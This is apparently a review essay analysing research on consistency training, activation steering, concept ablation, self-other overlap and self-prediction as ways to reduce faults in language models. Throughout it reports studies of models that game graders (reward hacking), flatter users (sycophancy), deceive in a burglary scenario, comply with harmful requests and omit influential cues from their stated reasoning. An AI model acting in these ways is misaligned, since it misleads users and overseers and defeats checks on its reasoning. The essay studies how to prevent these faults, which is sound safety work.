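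A plain-prompt response also never mentions the cue, so training a model to copy it can teach the model to leave the cue out of its reasoning even when the cue still affects its answer. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* found that after BCT, the model mentioned the cue less often than before, even when the cue had changed its answer. This matters to anyone who checks a model's reasoning for problems. The paper's alternative uses reinforcement learning to match only how often the model chooses the suggested answer with and without the cue, and doesn't constrain the reasoning. It reduced the effect of new cues as much as BCT on one model and more on the other, and mostly avoided the drop in mentions, but it needs many sampled responses for every question.

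This assumption matters more for safety. Irpan and colleagues selected jailbreak examples that the model already refused in plain form, and they warn that without this filter the training could make a model consistently unsafe. Han and colleagues' method also needs a prompt that reliably elicits the desired behavior. A developer must therefore be able to recognize good behavior before training the model to show it across prompts, and a model that starts out misaligned may not behave well even on the plain prompt.

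## When does consistency training reinforce bad behavior?

A model can be consistent in bad behavior as well as good. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, David Africa and Arathi Mani of the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave open models known faults and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. The training usually reduced two of the faults, rarely reduced a third and often made it worse, and had no systematic effect on the fourth. The paper's ICML 2026 listing is titled *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment*, which fits these mixed results better.

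### How the experiment worked

Researchers call a model with a deliberately induced fault a model organism. Africa and Mani used five models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, with five random seeds each, and two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, with one seed each. They induced four different faults separately in each of these 27 combinations of model and seed, producing 108 model organisms.

In phase 1, fine-tuning induced the fault:

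| Fault | Training data | Test | Average rate after phase 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (gaming a grader instead of doing the task) | About 1,000 low-stakes examples | 24 tasks, such as ones that allow a choice of lenient grader | 76.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 3,000 examples of risky financial advice | 56 open-ended questions | 18.0% |
| Spurious correlation | 2,019 restaurant reviews in which those that mention "ambiance" are always positive | 4,279 reviews that break the pattern | 40.3% |
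| Sycophancy | About 20 greatest-common-divisor problems in which the user is right | Problems in which the user is wrong | 77.6% |

In phase 2, the faulty model responded to new prompts, and a consistency method turned its responses into training labels. In phase 3, ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to produce those labels, and the researchers measured the fault again. Five methods worked this way:

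- Self-confidence samples three responses and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token.
- Diverse decoding generates three responses by different procedures, such as random sampling and always taking the likeliest token. It keeps the one that a separate ranking model scores highest.
- Multi-view consistency asks for an ordinary answer, one with step-by-step reasoning and one in a structured data format. It keeps the ordinary answer only if at least one of the others agrees with it.
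- Self-refinement has the model draft a response and then improve it.
- Self-rewarding has the model rate its own response from 0 to 5, and adds the score to the start of the text.

The other two methods, BCT and ACT, train directly on pairs of prompts with and without a cue. In every case, the consistency objective was the only loss in phase 3.

Africa and Mani report a total of 602 runs, but their tables list 682. The total includes 80 runs for BCT and ACT combined, while the tables list 80 for each.

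### Counting the runs that improved

The results varied widely between runs. Diverse decoding reduced reward hacking by 27.7 points on average, but the standard deviation was 28.6 points, and in about a fifth of runs the rate didn't fall. Africa and Mani therefore rely mainly on sign consistency, the share of runs in which the bad behavior became less common.

They reason that if the training had no systematic effect, the rate should fall in about half the runs. The chance that all 20 runs would go the same way is then 2 × (1/2)²⁰, or about two in a million. Since they tested 28 combinations of method and fault, they divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 28, which gives 0.0018.

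This test probably exaggerates the evidence that sycophancy increased. A run with no change counts as one that didn't fall, and a model that already agrees with every wrong answer can't get worse. The average starting rate was 77.6%, with a standard deviation of 28.5 points, so some models probably started near 100%. The test also treats runs as independent, although many start from the same base model.

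BCT and ACT had the largest effects. Each cell gives the average change in percentage points, then the number of runs out of 20 in which the fault became less common:

| Fault | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 (20) | −48.5 (19) |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 (19) | −17.5 (19) |
| Spurious correlation | +9.5 (6) | −13.2 (14) |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 (2) | +10.0 (7) |

The reductions in reward hacking and emergent misalignment are statistically significant for both methods. The rise in sycophancy is significant for ACT but not for BCT, and neither result on spurious correlations is significant.

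Part of the improvement may come from a loss of ability, since a model that has stopped giving usable answers will also hack fewer graders. After BCT, the models averaged 25.7% on MMLU and 1.5% on GPQA, a difficult science exam. Random guessing would score about 25% on either. The ACT models did little better. The extent of the damage is uncertain because the paper's MMLU tables conflict. The 482 label-generation runs average about 52% in the table grouped by method and about 33% in the one grouped by model.

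The label-generation methods had smaller effects on the 7–20B models. Here each cell gives the average change in points, then the share of runs in which the fault became less common. The last row is a control that trains the model on its single likeliest response to each prompt:

| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | −2.8 (44%) | 0.0 (45%) | +2.2 (28%) | +4.2 (12%) |
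| Diverse decoding | −27.7 (80%) | +0.2 (38%) | −3.9 (61%) | −1.7 (42%) |
| Multi-view consistency | −2.0 (44%) | −1.4 (74%) | +2.5 (36%) | +4.2 (20%) |
| Self-refinement | −11.6 (80%) | −5.3 (76%) | +0.1 (48%) | +7.8 (24%) |
| Self-rewarding | −1.5 (40%) | −1.9 (68%) | −2.7 (60%) | +6.0 (24%) |
| Greedy self-training (control) | −7.1 (70%) | −0.8 (80%) | +1.2 (40%) | −0.7 (30%) |

The only result for these five methods that passes the strict threshold is that self-confidence failed to reduce sycophancy. The pattern is clearer across all seven methods and both size groups combined. Emergent misalignment fell in 72% of runs, reward hacking in 63%, spurious correlations in 50% and sycophancy in 25%. ACT and BCT changed spurious correlations in opposite directions, so the 50% figure doesn't mean that no method affected them.

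### When picking the best response makes things worse

Africa and Mani prove a proposition about methods that generate several responses and keep the one with the highest score. The model generates k independent responses to a fixed prompt, and η(s) is the probability that a response with score s is misaligned. If η never falls as s rises, the selected response is at least as likely to be misaligned as a single response sampled from the model, and this probability never falls as k grows. If η never rises as s rises, both results reverse.

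The proof has three steps:

1. Let F(t) be the probability that one response scores t or less. All k responses must score t or less for the highest to do so, which has probability F(t)ᵏ. This is never larger than F(t), so selection shifts scores upward, and a larger k shifts them further.
2. The choice depends only on the scores. A selected response with score s is therefore misaligned with probability η(s), like any other response with that score. The overall probability is the average of η over the highest scores, compared with the average of η over ordinary scores for a single response.
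3. If η never falls as the score rises, shifting the scores upward can't lower its average. If η never rises, shifting them upward can't raise it.

Suppose half of a model's responses get a low score and half get a high score, and that 10% of the low-scoring and 30% of the high-scoring responses are misaligned. A single random response is misaligned 20% of the time. The higher-scoring of two responses has a high score three quarters of the time, so it is misaligned 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 30% = 25% of the time. Selecting from four responses raises the rate to 28.75%, and it can never exceed 30%. If instead 30% of the low-scoring and 10% of the high-scoring responses are misaligned, selecting from four lowers the rate from 20% to 11.25%.

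The proposition's heading says "iff", but the proof covers only one direction. Selection can also amplify misalignment when η rises and then dips slightly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact formula. If no two responses tie, selecting the best of N changes the rate of a behavior g by

$$N \cdot \mathrm{Cov}\big(g,\; U^{N-1}\big),$$

where U is the share of the model's responses that score no higher than the given one. The covariance is positive when the behavior is more common among high-ranked responses, and only then does selection amplify it.

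They tested this on questions in which the user states a wrong belief. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences. On 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Selecting the highest-scoring response made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others. The test involved no further training, so it isolates the effect of selection.

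### Why selection explains little of the result

Africa and Mani estimated η by sorting responses into ten groups by score. Most of the curves were nearly flat. For example, with diverse decoding and reward hacking on the 70B instruction-tuned model, the rate of misaligned responses ranged only from 47% to 56%. The rate among selected responses is a weighted average of points on the curve, so selection alone could not have moved it outside that range.

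Flat curves are not very surprising. The scores are log-probabilities, which measure how typical a response is of the model, not how aligned it is, and after phase 1 a misaligned response may be just as typical as a good one. The curves also combine many prompts, while the proposition concerns one prompt at a time, so opposite slopes on different prompts could cancel out. Shapira and colleagues found slopes in both directions.

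The main exception was reward hacking on the 8B instruction-tuned model, where the rate ranged from about 86% to 93%. The highest-scoring responses were the less misaligned ones, so the proposition predicts a reduction, although Africa and Mani interpret this curve as predicting amplification. The label-generation methods reduced reward hacking on that model by 14.9 points on average.

The proposition also covers only some of the methods. Only self-confidence and diverse decoding select the highest-scoring response, and diverse decoding doesn't draw its candidates independently from one distribution. The proposition also describes only the labels, and a model trained on them may change by more or less than they suggest.

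### The controls

To test selection directly, Africa and Mani varied the number of candidates from 1 to 16 on Llama-3.1-8B with reward hacking. With one candidate there is nothing to select, but reward hacking still fell by 15–22%, depending on the method. With 16 candidates it fell by only 7–10%. These appear to be relative changes from a starting rate of 22.78%.

This is weak evidence. Nearly all the changes are multiples of 1/41, which is consistent with a test of 180 responses in which 41 were hacks at the start. If so, the best and worst settings had 32 and 45 hacks, a difference that chance could easily produce. The results also conflict with the main experiment, where diverse decoding with three candidates cut reward hacking on the same model by 61.3 points, whereas using two or four candidates in this test slightly increased it.

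Greedy self-training is a better control. For each prompt, the model writes one response by always choosing the most likely next token, then trains on that response without any scoring, filtering or rewriting. Africa and Mani ran this on four models with five seeds each. Reward hacking fell in 14 of 20 runs and emergent misalignment in 16, so training on a model's own output is enough to reduce both faults somewhat. Self-confidence, multi-view consistency and self-rewarding reduced reward hacking no more than this control did. But in matched runs, diverse decoding reduced it by 28.9 points more than the control, and BCT by 34.4 points more, so self-training alone can't explain the largest improvements.

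Africa and Mani conclude that the main cause is distribution shift, meaning a difference between the labels and the responses the model would normally give. They define it as the KL divergence

$$\Delta_{\text{dist}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,P(\cdot\mid x))\big],$$

where P is the faulty model's distribution of responses and Q is the distribution of labels. But they never measured this quantity, so their case rests mostly on ruling out selection. The divergence also has no sign. It could show how far the labels differ from the model's usual responses, but not whether they differ in a good or a bad direction.

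Replacing half the labels with ones from an unmodified 8B Llama model doubled the relative reduction in reward hacking, from 19.5% to 39.0%. Using labels from the 70B instruction-tuned model instead shrank the reduction from 24.9% to 2.4%. The source of the labels seems to matter, and a more capable source isn't always better. However, the 19.5% and 24.9% baselines come from what should be the same setup with no replaced labels, so small differences in this experiment mean little.

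The evidence that selection causes the rise in sycophancy is even weaker. Africa and Mani point out that greedy self-training barely changed average sycophancy, while most of the consistency methods raised it. But in matched runs, only multi-view consistency was significantly worse than the control (by 7.2 points, p = 0.042, uncorrected for multiple tests), and it filters answers rather than picking the highest-scoring one. Self-confidence and greedy decoding both favor likely responses, so it is hard to see why only one would amplify sycophancy. Self-confidence samples its candidates randomly, which may explain some of the difference.

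Self-refinement raised sycophancy by 7.8 points. It starts from a greedy draft, as the control does, so the rewriting step may be responsible. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) found that language models' bias toward their own output grew as they refined it, and that bias could reinforce a habit of agreeing.

Another control used an external reward model to choose among the responses, as many developers do. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, but the average increase was just 1.5 points.

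### Brittle and coherent faults

Africa and Mani's broader explanation is that consistency training weakens brittle faults, which take different forms when the prompt or the sampling changes, and strengthens coherent ones, which stay much the same. In their samples, sycophantic responses followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise. The reward hacks varied widely, from guessing the test cases to repeating one question to inflate a count.

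Suppose a model hacks 76% of the time, in ten equally likely ways, and gives the same honest answer the other 24% of the time. Each hack has a probability of 7.6%, so the most likely single response is the honest one. Training on it would reduce hacking, even though most of the model's responses are hacks. If a model instead agrees with the user 78% of the time in the same words, its most likely response is sycophantic, and training on that response would make sycophancy more common.

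This fits the effect of greedy self-training on reward hacking but not on sycophancy, which the control should have increased. Greedy decoding also chooses one token at a time rather than comparing whole responses, so the match with real models is only approximate.

Africa and Mani measured coherence by comparing the labels that the 8B and 70B instruction-tuned models produced for the same prompts. The KL divergence between the two models' labels was about ten times as large for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This fits their explanation, but it compares two models, not one model under different conditions. Two faults are also too few to establish a general rule. A stronger test would be to measure the coherence of many faults first and then predict which ones consistency training will amplify.

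The results at 70B show why such a test is needed. Reward hacking increased in all ten label-generation runs, by 23.0 points on average. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models hack more coherently, but without an independent measurement, almost any result could fit that explanation. Emergent misalignment fell in all ten runs, by 22.2 points, spurious correlations fell in nine, and sycophancy fell in four. The ten runs for each fault come from two starting models, each with one seed and five methods, so they provide much less evidence than ten independent runs would.

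### Why sycophancy rose here but fell in other studies

Irpan and colleagues used the same two methods, BCT and ACT, to make ordinary models less sycophantic. Africa and Mani attribute the difference in results to the starting models. Their own models were already systematically sycophantic, so the plain-prompt responses used as targets were often sycophantic too.

This is a good reason to expect the training not to help, but it doesn't fully explain why sycophancy rose. A model that learned to respond to every prompt as it does to the plain one would become more sycophantic only if it were already more sycophantic on the plain prompt than on the one with the cue. The paper's example of a plain prompt is a request for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, which contains no opinion for the model to agree with.

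The loss of general ability may be part of the explanation, because a model that can no longer do the arithmetic can't correct the user. Africa and Mani also appear to recompute the plain-prompt targets from the model as it changes, so early errors could build up. Irpan and colleagues took their targets from the original model.

Most of the average increase in sycophancy from the label-generation methods comes from one model, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has had no instruction tuning. Its sycophancy rose by 19.8 points, while that of the instruction-tuned version fell by 0.2 points. The average increase across all five smaller models was about 4 points, so the other three must have changed very little on average. The 0.2-point drop is itself an average over five methods. Diverse decoding lowered the instruction-tuned model's sycophancy by 6 points, so the other four methods raised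 it by about 1 point on average. These results are fairly reassuring for developers who start from an instruction-tuned model, but some companies fine-tune base models.

A developer can make consistency training less dependent on the model behaving well on the plain prompt by choosing a different target. The reinforcement learning method in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* can train a model toward either the average or the lowest rate of a behavior across several related prompts. Targeting the lowest rate of sycophancy would help if the model behaves well on at least one of those prompts.

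Consistency training can also worsen a fault that researchers did not induce. Gautam and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B's responses sounded increasingly distressed as a user kept rejecting its work. BCT eliminated this pattern, but ACT made it slightly worse.

### Harmful requests and hidden aims

Africa and Mani also tested the models on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests on which a higher score means more harmful compliance. The average score rose from 0.003 after phase 1 to 0.113 after consistency training, and it increased in 489 of 494 runs. One passage in the appendix reverses the scale and incorrectly describes this as an improvement in safety. Runs with larger reductions in the induced fault tended to have larger increases in harmful compliance, though the correlation was weak (−0.23).

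The increase may partly reflect recovered ability, because the benchmark gives higher scores to more specific and convincing answers. The narrow training in phase 1 could have left the models unable to write such answers. Either way, a drop in the fault a developer is watching doesn't guarantee the model has become safer overall.

Africa and Mani did not test models that deliberately hide their aims. They expect such deception to be coherent, and if it is, their hypothesis predicts that consistency training would strengthen it. A deceptive model might also behave well on every plain prompt a developer checks. Training it to copy those responses could improve its behavior on prompts containing the cues used in training but leave it just as deceptive everywhere else.

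## Does constraining internal representations do more than constraining outputs?

Two models can produce the same text through different internal computations, so constraining activations might address faults that training on outputs misses, such as hidden deception. It is hard to tell whether it does, because most methods that constrain activations also use knowledge of the particular fault, while a KL penalty on outputs does not.

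### Finding a direction

In Qwen2.5-14B, the activations for one token at one layer are a list of 5,120 numbers. A direction is another list of the same length, and their inner product measures how far the activations lie along that direction. Adding certain directions to the activations makes a model show a trait such as flattery.

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced a way to find such directions, called persona vectors, in 2025. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, describe the procedure and retest it. The model answers questions under an instruction to show a trait and under an instruction to show its opposite, and a judge model discards answers that don't fit. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations on the two sets of answers:

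$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{anti-trait}}.$$

If activations had only two numbers, and averaged (3, 1) on flattering answers and (1, 1) on frank ones, subtracting the second average from the first would give the vector (2, 0). But the vector also includes any other difference between the two sets of answers, such as length or tone. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) avoids this by using the same response twice, once after an instruction that describes the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that describes the speaker as carefully cautious. The response's activations then differ only because of who the model has been told is speaking.

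Some methods use activations in a loss. Others alter the forward pass, the computation that turns an input into an output, and then remove the alteration after training:

| Method | What it changes | What the developer supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Self-other overlap | Loss | Matched prompts about the model and someone else |
| Learning from the Undesirable | Loss | Only the task data |
| Preventive steering | Forward pass | A direction for the unwanted trait |
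| Concept ablation fine-tuning | Forward pass | Directions for the unwanted concept |
| Persona-subspace projection | Forward pass | Descriptions of a reckless and a cautious speaker |

The last three are not auxiliary objectives, but like an auxiliary loss, they affect what a model learns by changing its gradients. They also show what happens when a constraint on a direction is absolute rather than one term in a summed loss.

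### Self-other overlap

*Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) draws on empathy research that links altruism to similar brain responses to one's own pain and other people's. Its loss is the mean squared difference between a model's activations on two matched prompts, measured at the output of one attention layer. One prompt says the model plans to steal an item and asks which room it would suggest to itself. The other replaces the model with a burglar named Bob. A model has no reason to deceive itself, so the researchers hoped making the activations more similar would make it honest with Bob too.

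In the test, the model wants to steal an expensive object, Bob asks where it is, and the model counts as deceptive if it names the room with the cheap object. The researchers trained each model with five random seeds:

| Model | Deceptive before | Told to be honest | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

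Scores on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, stayed level for Mistral and fell by about 0.4 points out of 10 for the other two. The models could still mostly tell their own beliefs from Bob's. In the two larger models, the training also carried over to a treasure-hunt story, where deception fell from about 100% to zero. Mistral still deceived 99.7% of the time in that story.

These tests are narrow. In the burglar scenarios the honest answer is always the room with the expensive object, so a model that had only learned to name that room would also pass. The loss is also symmetric, so a model could satisfy it by treating itself as it treats Bob. Discussing the paper on LessWrong, Vaiana said that the researchers in some sense want the honest activations to dominate. He also rejected criticism of the methodology, saying the aim was to test whether the training could remove deception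 under the paper's conditions, not whether it beat other methods. That is a fair defense of a first experiment, but it leaves open whether ordinary fine-tuning on a few honest answers would have worked as well.

The starting rate of deception also varies. The abstract of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* on the NeurIPS website reports that deception fell from 95.2% to 15.9% for the same Mistral model. Prompt wording may explain the difference, since Mistral deceived more often than chance only when the researchers told it how to begin its answer.

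The language-model experiments trained on the overlap loss alone. A second experiment combined it with a main objective that rewarded deception. One simulated agent earned rewards for luring another to a false landmark, and the researchers added the overlap loss and a term that kept the first agent's movements close to their original pattern. That agent ended up behaving more like one trained without the deceptive reward. This experiment is better evidence about auxiliary losses, but the agents were tiny networks in a simple game.

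### Resisting a simulated bad update

Nam, Kim and Jeong (2025), in *Learning from the Undesirable*, add a loss that needs no description of a fault. At each training step, they attach extra parameters to the model and move them one small step in the direction that makes the fine-tuning loss worse. They then penalize the resulting change in activations:

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{TK}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{l=1}^{K}\big\lVert \mathrm{sg}(h_{l,t}) - h'_{l,t}\big\rVert^2.$$

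Here h and h′ are the activations at token t and layer l before and after the bad step, and sg treats h as fixed. The model learns to keep its activations stable when its parameters move in a bad direction.

To test this, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 refusals of harmful requests, then trained it for five more steps on harmful answers. Attacks from the HEx-PHI set then succeeded 34.8% of the time after ordinary refusal training and 5.8% of the time with the extra loss. On a second set, PureBad, the rates were 55.0% and 10.0%. Five steps is a very short attack, so the results don't show how long the protection lasts.

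The step is "undesirable" only in that it makes the model do worse on the training data. If those data contained bad medical advice, the simulated step would make the model less likely to give it, and the penalty might make that tendency harder to remove. Nam and colleagues didn't test this.

They did run a direct comparison between constraining activations and constraining outputs. The output version replaces the squared distance with a KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after the bad step. These are the average scores after training on grade-school mathematics, where helpfulness combines a test of toxic language and a test of truthfulness:

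| Loss added to fine-tuning | Mathematics | Knowledge | Reasoning | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5 | 73.3 | 65.1 | 44.1 |
| Penalty on the size of activations | 53.6 | 73.0 | 65.5 | 43.3 |
| Output consistency | 53.9 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 44.9 |
| Activation consistency | 54.2 | 73.5 | 65.6 | 45.7 |

Activation consistency scored highest in every column, but beat output consistency by less than a point. Lowering λ from 5 to 1 or 0.1 made a larger difference, reducing the mathematics score to 48.1, which is lower than with no added loss. The method also tripled the time per training step, although a faster version that perturbs activations with steering vectors took only 1.7 times as long.

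### Adding a trait so that the model needn't learn it

Preventive steering adds εv to the activations h at one layer on every training example, where v is the persona vector for the unwanted trait, and stops adding it at test time. Pushing a model toward evil during training can keep it from becoming evil, though this seems backwards. A small calculation shows why this can work and why penalizing the trait can fail.

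Suppose the strength of a trait in a model's answers is c + d. The activation along the direction that researchers have found is c, and d is the activation along another direction that they have missed. Both start at 0, and the training data call for a strength of 1. Gradient descent on the squared error gives:

| During training | Learned c and d | Trait strength afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
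| Add a penalty λc² | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| Remove c from the activations | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| Add 1 to c | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Subtract 1 from c | 1 and 1 | 2 |

The penalty and the removal both block the known internal route to the trait, so the model learns the trait through the other one. Preventive steering supplies the trait that the training data would otherwise teach, so training doesn't have to change the activation along either route. Subtracting the trait during training makes the model learn more of it to compensate.

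Real models have shown the effect in the last row. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned Qwen models on bad medical advice while steering them away from a misalignment direction. Misaligned answers rose from about 24% to 50% in a 7-billion-parameter model and from about 19% to 28% in a 32-billion-parameter one, with three seeds at each size. Steering along random directions didn't increase misaligned answers.

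Grant and colleagues tested preventive steering, which steers a model toward a trait during training, by training Qwen2.5-7B on intensely evil answers. Ordinary training produced an evil score of 91.7 out of 100, and preventive steering with ε = 2 reduced it to 33.3. A random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait in place, so the reduction depends on the vector's direction. With ε = 9 the score fell to 2.8, but strong steering also kept the model from learning harmless features of the data. Even at ε = 2, when all the evil answers were in capital letters, the model wrote only 51% of its text in capitals, compared with 99% after ordinary training.

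The researchers also measured the gradient and found that ordinary training pushed the activations toward evil, while steering at ε = 2 reversed the push. The calculation predicts this reversal when a vector supplies more of a trait than the model needs to fit the data. This may be why steering also reduced evil in models that already had it. But when the researchers left the activations alone and removed only the part of the gradient along the evil vector, the model scored 89.6, almost the same as the 90.0 it reached without the removal, so it evidently had other ways to learn the trait.

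The results vary between traits and models. Steering lowered the hallucination (invented facts) score on Qwen2.5-7B only from 99.3 to 86.0. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering lowered the evil score to 55.8, while inoculation prompts lowered it to 0.9.

Steering with persona vectors can also affect behavior the vectors were not meant to describe. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) steered three models while training them on hallucinated answers. At the strongest setting, hallucination scores stayed at 70% or higher, but the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark fell from 61–91% to 4–22%. Training on the hallucinated answers had probably weakened the models' refusals, and steering restored much of what was lost. Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. In the largest model, it left compliance unchanged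 on one test of harmful requests and raised it from 42% to 59% on another. General knowledge scores barely moved, so a developer who checked only those would have missed these changes. Each result comes from a single run.

### Removing directions during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, introduced by Casademunt and colleagues in 2025, removes the unwanted directions instead. If the columns of Q are perpendicular directions of length 1, the operation is

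$$h \leftarrow h - QQ^{\top}h,$$

which sets the activations along those directions to zero. To find them, the original method compares a model's activations before and after the harmful fine-tuning, extracts the main directions of change, and has a person or another model read examples to decide which ones represent the unwanted concept. It therefore requires training the misaligned model first. Drake and Eberstadt report that the method reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and about sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

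Nadaf found the directions before any harmful training. Working with Qwen2.5-14B, he extracted four directions in each of four fields, including code and sports. The four sets overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would, which suggests that the model represents reckless speakers similarly whatever the subject. He then fine-tuned the model on narrowly harmful data, with and without removing the shared subspace (the set of all combinations of such directions) at three layers:

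| Removed during training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.7% |
| Persona subspace | 0.0% |
| Random subspace of equal rank | 27.5% |

Equal rank means that the random subspace had the same number of independent directions. The control shows that removing just any few directions would not have worked, though the persona subspace may also carry a larger share of the model's activity. Adding the persona subspace to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers, so it can cause misalignment without fine-tuning.

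In the small calculation, removing one direction fails because another is available. Nadaf's subspace may have covered all the directions that were easy to learn. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was trained on, with its score for doing so falling from 0.902 to 0.000, so removing the subspace may have left it unable to learn the training task at all. That score and the misalignment score come from the same alignment ratings, so they can't show whether the method removed misalignment or the ability to play any bad character.

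Applying the same projection to the weight gradients instead of the activations left misalignment at 26.6%. This agrees with what Grant and colleagues found when they deleted part of the gradient. Removing the subspace only after training, while the model was generating answers, eliminated just 36% of the misalignment.

Auxiliary losses on known directions have worked less well in the two attempts Nadaf cites. Chen and colleagues penalized activations along a trait direction, and the model represented the trait along other directions. Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalized features linked to misalignment, and the misalignment returned during a second pass through the data. Nadaf's projection still worked in a second pass.

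### Does the location matter, or the knowledge?

Nine tests by Riché and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison, and a KL penalty on outputs did worst in them. Among the established methods, preventive steering and inoculation prompting were best at keeping the wanted trait while suppressing the unwanted one, followed by concept ablation. The uncertainty is large, and the researchers took the directions for concept ablation from separate examples of the unwanted trait.

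Whether a method specifies the fault to avoid explains this ranking better than whether it constrains activations or outputs. Steering and inoculation prompting both specify the fault, even though inoculation prompting only names it in a prompt and constrains no activations. The KL penalty doesn't specify it. The closest comparisons between methods given the same information about the fault also show no consistent advantage for constraining activations. Nam and colleagues found differences of less than a point, and activation consistency training did better than its output-based counterpart on some sycophancy tests but worse on jailbreaks.

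LDIFS, the feature-distance penalty that had almost no effect in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, penalizes changes in every direction equally and uses no information about which ones are harmful. Strengthening the penalty might not make it selective, since the harmful part may be a tiny share of the total change. Nadaf found that the persona component made up only 0.3% of the weight change from fine-tuning in three misaligned models. If its share is similarly small in activations, a penalty strong enough to stop that component would also oppose nearly everything else the model was learning.

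The necessary knowledge can be fairly general. Nadaf needed only descriptions of reckless and cautious speakers, and Grant and colleagues found that applying the evil vector strongly also reduced sycophancy, from 94.1 to 59.2, but the sycophancy vector gave little protection against evil. The model must also be able to show a fault before the fault's direction can be estimated. In three of Riché and colleagues' tests, the model couldn't do so reliably, and the usual procedure for finding a persona vector discarded every pair of responses. They had to relax the procedure's rules, and steering then worked in two of the three tests.

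A fault that nobody has described is harder to constrain. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) presents a method that finds a direction from the weight changes during fine-tuning, without labeled examples, and then intervenes on the weight gradients. Nadaf's projection had no effect when applied to weight gradients. Directions found in the weights may work better for gradient interventions than directions found in activations, but a developer would need to test that on misalignment before relying on it.

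## Does learning to predict or report on itself change how a model behaves?

Self-prediction trains a model on targets taken from its own activations or answers, so unlike most methods that constrain activations, it doesn't need a description of the fault it should prevent. Its supporters hope this training will make the model simpler, more open about its faults or easier to cooperate with. The first experiments used small networks with essentially no values.

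### Small networks that predict their own activations

Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, gave small classifiers a second job. Besides naming the class of an input, each network had to predict the activations in one or more of its own layers. The loss was

$$L = w_c L_c + \frac{w_s}{n}\lVert \hat{a} - a\rVert^2,$$

where L_c is the cross-entropy for the class, a is the list of n activations and â is the network's prediction of them. The weights w_c and w_s set the balance between the two jobs. Activation consistency training treats its target activations as fixed, but this loss doesn't. Training can lower it by improving the prediction or by making the activations easier to predict.

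The three tasks were recognizing handwritten digits (MNIST), recognizing objects in small color photographs (CIFAR-10), and classifying film reviews as positive or negative (IMDB). Premakumar and colleagues trained ten networks for each setting. They expected the networks to become simpler, though not necessarily more accurate, and measured simplicity in two ways.

The first measure was the spread of the weights in the final layer. A narrow spread means that many weights are close to zero, so the network almost ignores some of its inputs. The second was the local learning coefficient, which describes how precisely the parameters must be set to keep the loss near its minimum. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then for small ε

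$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{k},$$

apart from logarithmic factors, and k is the coefficient. For a loss of w², the acceptable range of w shrinks in proportion to ε^(1/2), so k is 1/2. For the flatter loss w⁴, k is 1/4. A network with a lower coefficient tolerates more imprecision and in effect uses fewer parameters.

Self-prediction lowered both measures on all three tasks. Emphasizing it more in training usually lowered them further, although the spread of weights in the photograph networks showed no clear trend. The researchers removed the extra outputs before measuring, so the networks they compared had the same structure. They had to estimate the coefficient by random sampling and chose the settings by inspecting the loss curves, so the ordering of the networks is more trustworthy than the exact values.

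Accuracy mostly stayed level or fell slightly, with a small gain on film reviews. But the digit networks with the narrowest hidden layers (64 and 128 units) failed to learn the digits properly at the two highest self-prediction weights, as expected if self-prediction competes with the main task for capacity. Workable weights ranged from about 1 for photographs to 500 for film reviews.

### The copying objection

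In the digit networks, the layer that makes the prediction receives the same activations it has to predict, so it could copy them. If the prediction is â = Wa, setting W to the identity matrix I, which leaves its input unchanged, brings the self-prediction loss to zero without the network learning anything.

The researchers replied that this doesn't happen. W moved toward the identity during training, but the difference between them did not approach zero. The effects also persisted when the network had to predict an earlier layer, whose activations the final layer doesn't receive directly. They added that self-prediction differs from weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, because its gradient depends on the data.

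This answers the objection as stated, but it doesn't show that self-knowledge made the networks simpler. The gradient of the self-prediction loss with respect to the activations, leaving out the factor w_s/n, is

$$2(W-I)^{\top}(W-I)\,a.$$

Early in training, when W is close to zero, this gradient is roughly 2a, which is also the gradient of a penalty on the size of the activations. A fair test would therefore compare self-prediction with such a penalty, or with predicting another network's activations. Premakumar and colleagues compared it only with using no extra loss.

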